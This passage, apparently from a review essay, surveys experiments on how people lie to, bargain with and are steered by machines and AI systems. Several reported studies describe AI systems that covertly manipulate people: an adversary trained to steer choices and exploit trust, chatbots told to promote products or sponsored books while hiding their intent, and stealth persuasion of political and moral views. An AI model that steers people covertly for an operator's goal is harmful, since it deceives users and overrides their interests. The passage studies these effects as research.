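| Machine, clear rules | 51% | 39% | 10% | 1.2 points |
| Human, hidden rules | 60% | 19% | 21% | 1.2 points |
| Machine, hidden rules | 42% | 11% | 47% | 2.2 points |

Students treated the two auditors almost identically when the rules were clear, but exaggerated nearly twice as much to the machine as to the human when the rules were hidden. This was mainly because their lies to the machine were bigger. Of the 38 students who faced the machine under hidden rules, 16 were honest, 18 claimed a 6, and only 4 told a smaller lie. The share who lied at all was also higher with the machine, at 58% against 40%, but in groups this small that difference could be due to chance.

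The missing information may explain part of the split. Students who know that each extra point adds to the risk can settle on a moderate lie, but those who know nothing about the risk may assume that all lies are equally dangerous, which leaves them to choose between honesty and claiming the full €90. Students who described themselves as willing to take risks lied more often and told bigger lies, as one would expect if they saw the decision as a gamble.

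But hidden rules had a much weaker effect when a human was checking, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that students cared less about looking dishonest to a machine, and that lying to it felt more like placing a bet than doing wrong. This fits the lying-cost model and the coin-toss experiment by Cohn and colleagues, where the extra cheating also consisted of implausibly large claims.

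Students told bigger lies to the machine under hidden rules, but perceived error-proneness probably doesn't explain this. Most thought that humans make more mistakes than machines, and among those who lied, students facing the auditor they considered more error-prone exaggerated by about 0.8 points more. That should have led to bigger lies to the human. Beliefs about which auditor had more discretion made no clear difference.

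It is harder to explain why the gap disappears with clear rules, because a student who dislikes looking dishonest to a human should dislike it whether or not the rules are known. Stating the odds of punishment may make lying look like a permitted move in the game. Or clear rules may have made the human more like a machine. The experimenter only drew balls from an urn and used no judgment, so students had less reason to think about what kind of person was judging them. If the second explanation is right, a manager who keeps some discretion might still get more honesty than an algorithm with published rules.

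Under clear rules, the share of liars was 48% with the human auditor and 49% with the machine, but the groups had only 48 and 41 students, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points. It would probably have detected a threefold increase in the amount of cheating, like the one Cohn and colleagues found. Two features of the experiment may also have narrowed the gap. A person still looked at the winner's card in the machine sessions, and even a punished liar went home with €15, so nobody risked anything as serious as losing a job.

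An operator who publishes the rules of an automated check may stop people from lying to it more than they would to a human, but publishing the rules does not make people honest. Almost half of the students lied even when the rules were clear, and the clearest effect of publishing them was to turn many of the biggest lies into smaller ones.

An operator may also use an AI boss to supervise work that nobody supervised before. The right comparison is then no supervision rather than a human auditor, and people may become more honest. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite two studies in which people cheated less in the presence of a robot or a digital avatar that showed awareness of them than when they were alone, even though it could not intervene. These findings are still compatible with moral corruption in the sense used here, since the same people might have been more honest with a human in the room.

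### Resisting surveillance

Workers who object to being watched by software can lie to it, but they can also complain, put in less work or look for ways around it. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared reactions to monitoring by algorithms and by humans in four experiments. In the first, 107 people recalled times they had been under surveillance. In the next two, 157 and 117 people came up with ideas while a human or an algorithm monitored and evaluated them. In the last, 814 people imagined working in a call centre.

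People under algorithmic surveillance criticised it more in the first three experiments, and felt they had less autonomy in all but the second. They also did worse on the idea tasks. In the recall and call-centre experiments, they reported a stronger intention to resist.

Only the idea tasks show a change in behaviour. People who intend to resist might not do so, especially when the job is hypothetical, and people who recall being watched by an algorithm may be thinking of worse episodes than people who recall being watched by a manager. The drop in performance also conflicts with the slogan experiment, in which workers managed by an algorithm wrote slogans of about the same quality. Discomfort may impair generating ideas under observation more than it impairs writing slogans, or the algorithms may have differed in how intrusive they seemed.

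These results help show whether people mind control because it signals distrust or because it restricts them, a question left open by the hidden cost of control. An algorithm probably signals less distrust than a suspicious manager, yet people resented it more and felt less free, which suggests that the restriction matters a good deal. Its perceived purpose may matter too. When Schlund and Zitek presented the call-centre algorithm as a way to help workers develop rather than to evaluate them, people felt a smaller loss of autonomy and had less intention to resist. The algorithm had reduced helpfulness only when it evaluated people, so evaluation may be what people object to in both cases.

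Resisting surveillance isn't moral corruption in itself. A worker who covers a webcam during a lunch break, for example, hasn't cheated anyone. Resistance also runs counter to drift, because the operator installed the system to get more or better work and may get less work, and worse work, instead. Records from real workplaces are needed to tell whether drivers and warehouse workers turn resentment of surveillance into misconduct.

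### Presenting oneself to an AI judge

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe that AI particularly values analytical qualities. The researchers studied this mainly in the selection of job and university candidates. Candidates also play down their intuition, according to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works.

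An article by the same team, reprinted as AAPL's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), concludes that such tools "change people", but the experiments only support the narrower conclusion that the tools change how people describe themselves. A nurse who relies on both intuition and careful reasoning might mention only the reasoning in an application to an AI, but nothing suggests that the nurse would then value intuition less or ignore it on the ward. The researchers attribute the change to a belief about what the assessor wants, so if the nurse learned that the AI gave credit for intuition, the next application would probably mention it.

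So, on the present evidence, candidates are changing how they present themselves rather than what they prefer. People do the same for human interviewers, stressing teamwork to one company and independence to another. AI interviewers differ in that many candidates may hold the same belief about them and so adjust in the same direction. Candidates' guesses about what human interviewers like might vary from one interviewer to the next.

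Such beliefs can be wrong, and they can change, as they did when Abel and colleagues told volunteers what their AI grader would look for. Telling candidates what its system measures would be a simple way for an employer to find out how much of their analytical self-presentation depends on a mistaken guess.

The finding also complicates the idea of drift, because candidates move toward what they imagine the system favors, which may have little to do with its actual objective. Goergen and colleagues warn that this change could alter who gets selected and make assessments less valid. If an operator were looking for intuitive nurses, for example, applicants would hide the quality the AI was meant to find. An operator looking for analytical people might only get more candidates who claimed to be analytical.

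Candidates who present themselves as analytical to an AI assessor are not necessarily being dishonest either. They may be choosing which of their real qualities to mention, as job applicants ordinarily do, or they may be lying about having an analytical temperament. To tell how much moral corruption is involved, researchers would need to measure independently how analytical the candidates are, and compare how much they exaggerate to human and AI assessors.

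A performance could still become a habit. Someone who describes themselves as analytical in forty applications, and gets a job that way, may start to believe it and work accordingly. The experiment in which people adopted opinions that researchers had falsely recorded as theirs makes this conceivable. To find out, researchers could have an AI or humans assess the same people repeatedly, then months later ask those people to describe themselves privately and to choose between analytical and intuitive tasks.

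## Experiments on AI counterparties: offers, exploitation and lies

Lying to an AI counterparty or underpaying it hurts the operator, so neither can be drift toward the operator, although either may be moral corruption. The traveller with the broken suitcase can overstate its price to the airline's chatbot, for example, and a supplier can give a firm's purchasing software a worse deal than a human buyer would get. Accepting an AI's low offers helps the operator and wrongs nobody. The airline gains if its chatbot offers the traveller far too little and the traveller accepts because it's only a machine.

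### Lying to a form, a recording and a chatbot

In the coin-toss experiment by Maréchal and colleagues, 468 students in Zurich each tossed a coin ten times, usually at home. They earned 2 Swiss francs for every toss they reported as successful, up to 20 francs (about $20). Some reported their results to an experimenter, either on a Skype call without video or in a text chat. Others filled in an online form or spoke to an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

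Half of all tosses should fail. If people report a fraction m of their failures as successes, the share of tosses they report as successes is p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so the researchers could estimate the cheating rate as m = 2p − 1.

| How students reported | Tosses reported as successful | Estimated cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Call with a human | About 54% | 7.6% |
| Chat with a human | About 56% | 11.8% |
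| Call with a recorded voice | About 60% | 20.2% |
| Online form | About 62% | 23.4% |

About 21% of those who reported to a machine claimed eight or more successes, compared with 8% of those who reported to a human. Honest reporting would give 5.5%. The difference between the two groups that reported to a human could easily be due to chance, so it seems to matter little whether people speak or type. A recorded human voice didn't make people honest.

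The experimenters knew every student's name and had promised not to ask about the results, so neither anonymity nor fear of awkward questions explains the gap. Fear of losing the money doesn't explain it well either, because cautious students cheated about as much as risk-takers. In a separate survey, 156 people imagined taking part. With the recorded voice, they expected to feel less as if another person were present and to care less about what the experimenter thought of them. This supports the social image argument, though people may be wrong about how they would feel.

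The students took part in 2013 and 2014, and neither machine was an AI. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when nobody is listening, but not when software replies sensibly. *Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024) came closer to testing the latter by having people report a private random draw, which determined their pay, to either a chatbot or a human. The study also varied how far the chatbot or human showed signs of agency. These signs made people more honest with the human but not with the chatbot. An earlier version of the study reported the least honesty toward a chatbot that could not show agency and the most toward a human who could.

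Biener and Waeber found that people were as honest with an ordinary online form as in a chat with a human, whereas the Zurich students cheated about twice as much with a form as with a human. It is therefore unclear whether a firm that replaces its clerks with a form should expect more lies. There is more consistent evidence that people lie more when the clerks are replaced with a machine that talks.

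Automated agents can save a firm money even if people lie to them more than they would to a clerk. The average student who used the form cost the Zurich researchers about 1.6 francs more than one who called, out of a possible 20. A firm whose customers behaved the same way would still save money if a clerk cost more than 1.6 francs per claim, so it might knowingly accept more lying. The University of Michigan School of Information, summarising an article by Alain Cohn, one of the researchers, is therefore putting it a little too strongly when it says that automated agents can save firms money only if people are honest with them.

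### Choosing a machine to lie to

Maréchal and colleagues ran a second experiment that tested whether dishonest people seek out machines. A new group of 380 students reported ten coin tosses through an online form, then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report the new results through the form or in a call with the experimenter. About half chose each. For each extra success they had claimed in the first set, students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form.

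Cheats probably prefer the form more strongly than this, because some honest students also get eight or nine successes, and they have no reason to avoid a human. Students knew beforehand that the later session would start with a short Skype call whichever option they chose, so those who chose the form avoided only having to tell the experimenter their results.

The researchers suggest that firms could offer customers both channels and concentrate their checks on those who choose the machine. This might work for a while, but cheats could switch to the telephone once they learned how the firm chose whom to check. Many honest students also chose the form, perhaps because it was quicker, so some honest customers would probably face extra checks too.

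People may make the opposite choice when they have nothing to hide and are waiting for an offer. In *For What It's Worth*, an experiment with 480 people, Erlei and colleagues let responders in an ultimatum game choose whom to bargain with. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports that many of them preferred a human to an autonomous AI, even when this cost them money. If both results hold outside the laboratory, customers might choose an insurer's chatbot when inflating a claim but ask for a person when negotiating a settlement.

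### Exploiting a partner that cooperates

The people who lied about coin tosses took money from a research budget, whereas someone who exploits a partner in a game takes advantage of a particular player. People seem to find such exploitation easier when the partner is an AI, judging by the earlier results from Karpus and colleagues on returning cooperation and from de Melo and colleagues on guilt.

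Karpus and colleagues later compared several populations and found that cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries. The machine penalty therefore seems to depend partly on custom, and a result from one country may not apply in another. This matters for the bargaining experiments below, because the largest used only Americans and another used only people at a Japanese university.

### Bargaining with people labelled as AI

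A two-player game can show that people offer an AI less, but not whether they would rather avoid dealing with it at all. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) added a third player. They analyzed data from 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Players made proposals by moving around an on-screen grid, where each cell represented one possible split. Any two players could make a deal by staying on the same cell for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. All three could also agree.

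Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes, so delay reduced what everyone could earn. The same three people played ten rounds together, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus, which could reach £3.06.

The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human and none knew their own label. Players labelled AI therefore had no reason to bargain differently, and any loss they suffered had to come from how others reacted to the label. The deception seems to have worked, since only 9% said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI.

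In groups that contained both labels, the players labelled AI earned about 18% less:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | 99.6p | 87.3p |

The last two rows show how much of the loss came from exclusion and how much from worse terms. Players labelled AI were part of the deal 4.7 percentage points less often, and a deal was worth about 93p on average, so exclusion cost them about 4.4p per round. They were part of a deal in about 86% of rounds and earned 12.3p less when they were, so worse terms cost them about 10.6p per round. On this calculation, worse terms account for 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%.

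Godazgar and colleagues took their game from Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues, who had used it to study gender. In that earlier experiment, women earned less than men, mostly because other players left them out of deals. A regulator who checked only whether people with AI representatives reached agreements would miss most of their earnings gap, though he would detect a gap like the one for women this way.

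Players already offered the AI worse terms in their opening proposals. An equal division would give each player 4 points, but players who faced one human and one AI opponent initially offered the human about 3.3 points and the AI about 2.5. Even in deals that all three players accepted, the AI label reduced earnings by about 12p. The last player to join these deals got 2.6 points fewer than the first, but players labelled AI were no more likely to join last. After the researchers accounted for the order of joining, the AI label still reduced earnings by about half a point.

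Most of the money that players lost by being labelled AI seems to have gone to the other players. In groups of two humans and one AI, the humans earned 88.2p each and the AI 65.9p. In groups where everyone had a human label, each player earned 80.5p. Both kinds of group earned about £2.42 in total, and each human earned nearly 8p more a round with an AI in the group. But players who made a deal with just one partner did not clearly keep more for themselves when that partner was labelled AI. They kept 5.4 points on average with an AI and 5.3 with a human.

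### Why the label lowered offers

The experiment wasn't designed to show whether players cared less about treating an AI fairly or just expected it to accept less. Players faced the same opponents for ten rounds, which gave them time to notice that the supposed AIs bargained much like anyone else, but the gap did not clearly shrink. This is some evidence that the gap didn't come from a mistaken belief that AIs would accept less. Such a belief could still have lasted, because a player whose low offer is accepted doesn't learn whether a human would have accepted it too.

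Half the groups read that the AI players were autonomous agents, and the other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. If people underpay an AI because they think it harms no one, they should treat it better when it acts for a person. The gap was 16.0p for autonomous agents and 14.8p for delegates, and the difference was less than 1p in the researchers' main model. But that estimate is very uncertain, and calling the AI a delegate could have narrowed the gap by as much as 8p, about half of it, or widened it by as much as 7p.

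So the experiment gives no good evidence that people can escape the penalty by telling others that an AI represents them. Players may even have thought worse of people for sending software to bargain for them. Yet afterwards, participants were fairly willing to let an AI handle their own future negotiations, rating their willingness at 4.1 on a six-point scale. They may not have realised that other people would probably make their AI worse offers too.

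Familiarity with AI may not remove the penalty either. People under 30 initially offered humans about 0.9 points more than they offered AIs, while the gap was only 0.5 points among people aged 50 or over. If younger people are more used to AI, a penalty caused by unfamiliarity should have been smaller among them. The comparison was unplanned, but it was the only one of 25 demographic tests that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

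About three in ten of the people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, many because they or a partner dropped out. Godazgar and colleagues could not say whether dropping out varied with the label. A more basic limitation is that no AI took part, so the result concerns only the label. A real AI might bargain well enough to make up for the 18%, or badly enough to lose more.

### Bargaining with a real AI

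Some companies already let AI systems bargain for them. Fu and colleagues mention Walmart, which uses chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and the clothing retailer ASOS, whose bot haggles with customers. For their own experiment, they recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka and divided them into three equal groups. The first group bargained with other humans. The second bargained live with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that the AI's points would go to nobody. The third also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the AI's points could determine what another participant earned.

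Two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player proposed a split. If the second player refused it, the second player made a counterproposal, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final proposal. If the second player refused the final proposal, both got nothing. Each extra stage multiplied the first player's payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

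Suppose both players care only about money. At the final stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, which would be worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 after two delays. To get a deal at the second stage, the second player would have to match that by offering 60 points, which would be worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 after one delay. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 after one delay. The first player can therefore open by offering 16 points, and the second player should accept.

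Almost nobody opened that low, whether the opponent was a human or an AI:

| Opponent | Average opening offer from people | Opening offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.7 points | 85.3% |
| AI, points go to nobody | 38.2 points | 86.0% |
| AI, points may go to a person | 38.3 points | 97.6% |

In Osaka, people offered the AI about 8% less than they offered humans, whereas in the three-player game they offered players labelled AI 20–28% less. One reason may be that a proposer in Osaka needed the AI to accept, while a proposer in the three-player game could offer an AI very little and still make a deal with the other opponent. If so, the gap between offers to humans and offers to AIs should be larger in markets where people can choose other partners.

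The lower offers in Osaka are poor evidence of moral corruption, because the people making them knew that nobody would receive the AI's points. These people also treated the AI about as well as it treated them, since its opening offer was 40 points in 253 of 260 cases.

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found even less of a penalty. In their ultimatum game, people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Their behaviour generally didn't depend on whether the algorithm was designed to imitate people or to maximise its gains, or on whether the researchers explained the algorithm. However, people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings benefited a human.

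### When a human benefits

In Osaka too, having a human beneficiary mattered, but it affected only how people responded to the AI's offers. People refused 14% of low offers when the AI's points went to nobody, and only 2% when the points might go to another participant, so that a refusal could cost that person money. People did not offer the AI more when it had a human beneficiary, although a low offer could also leave that person with less.

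Both results are harder to interpret because of how the researchers introduced the beneficiary. To avoid suggesting how people should behave, they told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, and left them to work out that their opponent's points might go to someone else. Some may have overlooked this when making offers. Others may have believed that they would receive the points of the AI they were facing, in which case accepting its offers was selfish. Each group also had only 26 people, and the percentages include several decisions from each person.

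The experiments suggest that a human beneficiary can reduce the machine penalty but does not reliably do so. In the dictator game described earlier, people shared more when they knew that a person would receive the machine's money. But Dvorak and colleagues found worse treatment even when a real person collected what ChatGPT won, and Godazgar and colleagues found no clear difference when the AI was described as a delegate. A dictator only has to decide how much to share, while players in a three-way contest are trying to reach a deal before the money runs out and may not think much about who an opponent is playing for.

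### Fair behaviour by the AI

The penalty can also depend on how the AI behaves. Godazgar and colleagues cite work by Wang, Song and colleagues in which AI agents overcame the machine penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. The altruistic agents' failure fits the finding by Karpus and colleagues that people readily exploit an AI that cooperates with them. A partner that is generous whatever people do gives them little reason to be generous in return. The altruistic agents' failure also supports the forecast that requiring AI systems to cooperate with everyone could make exploiting them normal.

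In another study, by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, people contributed to a group and learned only how the group as a whole had behaved. Their cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether it included an AI. People who can't tell what each partner contributed may be unable to single out the AI.

Both results count against the idea that AI counterparties make people worse just by being machines. They are also compatible with the lasting gap in the three-player game, because the players labelled AI in that game were ordinary people who bargained like everyone else, so their opponents never met an AI that stood out as fair. An operator who wants customers to treat its AI well may do better to make it firm but fair than as accommodating as possible.

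### Accepting low offers from an AI

People may also accept worse treatment from an AI than from a human. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) describes a single-round ultimatum game with 626 people and $1 to divide. The researchers told some participants they were playing against another person and others they were playing against a recently developed AI. Everyone saw the same preset offer of 10 cents for the participant and 90 cents for the other player. The acceptance rate was 49.2% among those who thought the offer came from an AI and 37.5% among those who thought it came from a human.

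At these rates, a proposer who offered 10 cents would earn an average of 44 cents as an AI and 34 cents as a human. An operator who wanted to make low offers would therefore earn more by having software make them. But offering half would earn even more in this game, 50 cents if everyone accepted. Offering 10 cents would beat that only if more than 56% of people accepted.

The calculation could change when refusing takes more effort. The participants gave up only 10 cents by refusing, whereas a traveller who rejects an airline's settlement may have to spend an evening writing a complaint. If that effort makes most people accept low offers, the airline could profit from an AI that provokes fewer refusals.

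The study attributes the result to people's beliefs about AI. In two smaller surveys, people thought that a typical AI decides mainly by reason and a typical person mainly by feeling. People who think they are facing a rational opponent may behave more rationally, which here means accepting 10 cents rather than getting nothing. In the game, participants' views of the other player were statistically consistent with this account. But they gave those views after deciding, so some may have called the AI rational to justify having accepted its offer.

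Another possibility is that people refuse low offers partly to punish an insult, and feel less insulted by a machine. The workers who reacted less strongly to disappointing ratings and dismissals from an algorithm may also have felt less insulted. Other people refuse because they dislike getting much less than someone else, whoever makes the offer. That would explain why half of the participants still rejected the AI's offer.

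Neither explanation requires a preference shift, since a person who takes 10 cents from an AI may still refuse 10 from a human.

### Why people sometimes refuse an AI more often

Other experiments did not find that people tolerate more from an AI. In an experiment in Osaka, people accepted low offers from humans and from the AI equally often when nobody received the AI's points. But those offers were much less insulting, since the AI nearly always offered 40 points out of 100. People may have felt too little anger for knowing that the offer came from an AI to reduce it much.

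Fu and colleagues also describe a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues in which people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans. They were less likely to refuse the AI's favourable offers. In a repeated game, people may refuse a bad offer to teach the opponent to offer more next time. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* cites an experiment by Treiman and colleagues in which people tried to train an AI to be fair in this way, and its own game had only one round to remove that motive. Operators may therefore find it easier to underpay people in one-off dealings, such as insurance claims, than in regular ones, such as weekly orders from a supplier.

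An operator can also gain when people think its AI knows more than they do. In a study by Shen and Jin, which Fu and colleagues summarise, people imagined negotiating as consumers. They moved their counteroffers less when the other side was an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from poorer backgrounds, so if it holds in real sales, the least likely to haggle might be the buyers who can least afford to overpay.

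Sometimes the AI may just bargain well. In a study by Chen and Huang (also summarised by Fu and colleagues), human retailers negotiated wholesale prices with suppliers run by language models. The results were mostly similar to those between humans, but the AI suppliers obtained higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange formal offers, not chat freely. The higher prices help the AI's operator, but they may reflect the supplier's skill or the retailers' weak position more than any change in how people behave toward a machine.

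## Experiments on steering and on effects that last

The claim that dealing with an AI brings people closer to what its operator wants needs evidence that an AI can move people toward its own objective and that the change outlasts the encounter. Most experiments have tested only one of these.

### Training a program to steer people

According to the theory of induced shifts, a system rewarded for what people do later can learn to influence them now. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tried this on real people in three tasks, using the same method for each.

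The researchers began by recording people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, which controlled the network's observations or rewards at each turn and scored points when the network behaved as the researchers wanted. They used this simulated person because training the adversary on real people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new people.

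In the choice task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just pay more for the target. The 157 people who faced it still chose the target 70% of the time, though one might expect 50% from equal rewards. The adversary placed rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and on the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one, so people never saw many of the other square's rewards.

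The reaction task had 350 trials. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about how any individual was doing. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people made more mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

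The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a person could send up to 20 units. The amount sent was tripled, and the adversary decided how much of it to return. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal. The profit-seeking adversary returned a lot in the early rounds, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair one. The fair adversary left a smaller gap between the two sides than random repayments did. If a person sent 10 units, for example, it returned about 30% of the resulting 30, leaving each side with roughly 20.

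These results are good evidence that a machine can learn to steer people toward a goal someone else has chosen. The steering also depended on how people make choices. In simulations of the choice task, an adversary trained on human data got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time, and an adversary trained on that algorithm got the model of human choices to pick the target only 58% of the time.

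However, the experiments show changes in belief, not in preference. In the choice task, people wanted smiley faces throughout, and the adversary only controlled what they learned about where to find them. In the trust game, the adversary misled them about how it would behave later. Each task took a single session, with no later test of whether people still favoured the target square or had become warier of strangers.

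A platform that has logged millions of its drivers' decisions has the kind of data needed to build such a model. Operators could also use the method for better ends. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, researchers trained an AI on simulated players to manage a shared resource, then tested it on groups of people. The groups produced a larger surplus than under the best alternative rule, but shared it less equally. Even a well-meant objective can therefore steer people toward an outcome some of them would not have chosen.

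### Sales assistants with a hidden goal

A shop's chatbot is an AI counterparty that can steer people with words as well as rewards. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers told the assistant to favour one product subtly and without lying, and varied which one. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. For example, 68% might choose product A when steered toward it, but only 32% when steered toward product B.

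People also rated the favoured product as 19% more attractive. About 39% didn't notice the steering, but it also worked on those who did. But nobody had to buy anything, so people without a strong view lost nothing by following the assistant's advice.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people rate the options in imagined financial or emotional dilemmas before and after talking to an AI. One agent tried to help, while others secretly promoted a harmful option, such as a product that didn't exist. People who talked to a basic manipulative agent shifted to a harmful option in 61% of financial cases, compared with 28% for the helpful agent (the abstract gives 62% and 36%). In emotional dilemmas the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the agent established psychological tactics made no clear difference to how many people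 shifted.

Part of the gap came from the helpful agent's good advice. It led people to switch to the best option in 32% of financial cases, compared with 5% for the basic manipulative agent. Another group that decided without any AI would have shown how much of the gap came from manipulation and how much from good advice.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which used real rewards. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Readers used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time.

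| How readers were shown the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

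Most of the influence came from the instruction to persuade, since the neutral chatbot influenced readers hardly more than the search page did. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but readers were especially likely to choose one when the chatbot expressed doubts about the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. The labels made no statistically significant difference to readers' choices.

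Salvi and colleagues then offered each reader $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored and that the chatbot had promoted them, readers in the persuasion groups became about 5 percentage points less likely to keep theirs, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds.

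The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots produced real conviction. Keeping the book cost a dollar, so the choice to keep it is stronger evidence than a rating. But a reader may be equally happy with any of a hundred novels, so a chatbot could change which one they buy without changing their taste. A better test would be to have the chatbot promote historical novels, then check whether readers chose more of them a month later on an ordinary search page.

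None of these experiments included a human salesperson, so they show that an AI can steer customers but not that it corrupts them more than a shop assistant on commission would. Companies do, however, have a commercial motive to steer customers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Companies can show advertisements without secretly steering anyone, but advertisers would presumably pay more for a method that achieves 61% than for one that achieves 22%.

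### How long persuasion lasts

The best comparison with humans comes from research on public issues rather than sales. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, while human persuaders moved them by 7.3. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on their views had fallen by about six-sevenths, to 1.9 points. It was still larger than the humans' effect, which had fallen to 0.4 points and was indistinguishable from zero. In another study from the same paper, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

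An AI boss or a firm's chatbot can repeat its message, which might make up for this decay. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing repeated influence in ordinary life. The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot followed an instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other people had the same chatbot without this instruction.

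The eight weeks shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. At the end, some of the people whose chatbot had been neutral had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

One reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. But the effect was also small among those who did, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the influence built up.

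People were also slightly more likely to call the persuasive chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it. A customer who feels steered can switch to another chatbot, but a driver may have to keep using the app they depend on for income.

An AI boss can also attach its message to every fare and every shift without waiting for an opportunity, so the result is weaker evidence about bosses than about chatbots. It is still a reason not to assume that many small pushes add up to a large change.

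Velez and colleagues measured the effect on opinions about basic income at the end of the eight weeks, so they don't show how much of it would have lasted. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which expressed a favourable view of it to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Some influence can evidently last for weeks when people devote a conversation to the subject.

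Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot's influence on moral views did not fade over a similar period. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a less able relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then covertly argued for a more lenient view of acts rated high and a stricter view of those rated low. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and were 6.8 when 47 of the people returned after 14–16 days. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 at the follow-up. Conversations with a neutral chatbot about other scenarios did not change ratings.

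High ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise when people answer a question twice, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, because averaging high and low ratings could hide movements in both directions. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this explanation, but the sample is small. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts. Nobody had a chance to commit one, and someone who has become more lenient about nepotism in a questionnaire might still refuse to hire a cousin.

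Talking to an AI can also increase people's preference for it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among the 981 people analysed, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 76% (people could choose both). The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics. Preference for AI rose by almost 12 percentage points among those told to discuss personal matters and hardly changed among those given impersonal topics.

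Of these results, this one is the closest to drift toward the operator, since OpenAI benefits if people bring more of their lives to ChatGPT. But it may still reflect a change in what people believe about the AI. In the team's shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive than they had expected, and learning that a service is good is an ordinary reason to use it again. On the last day, the trial measured what people said they would choose, but it didn't check whom they later talked to. Many of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or missed too many tasks, and those who disliked the conversations may have been the most likely to leave.

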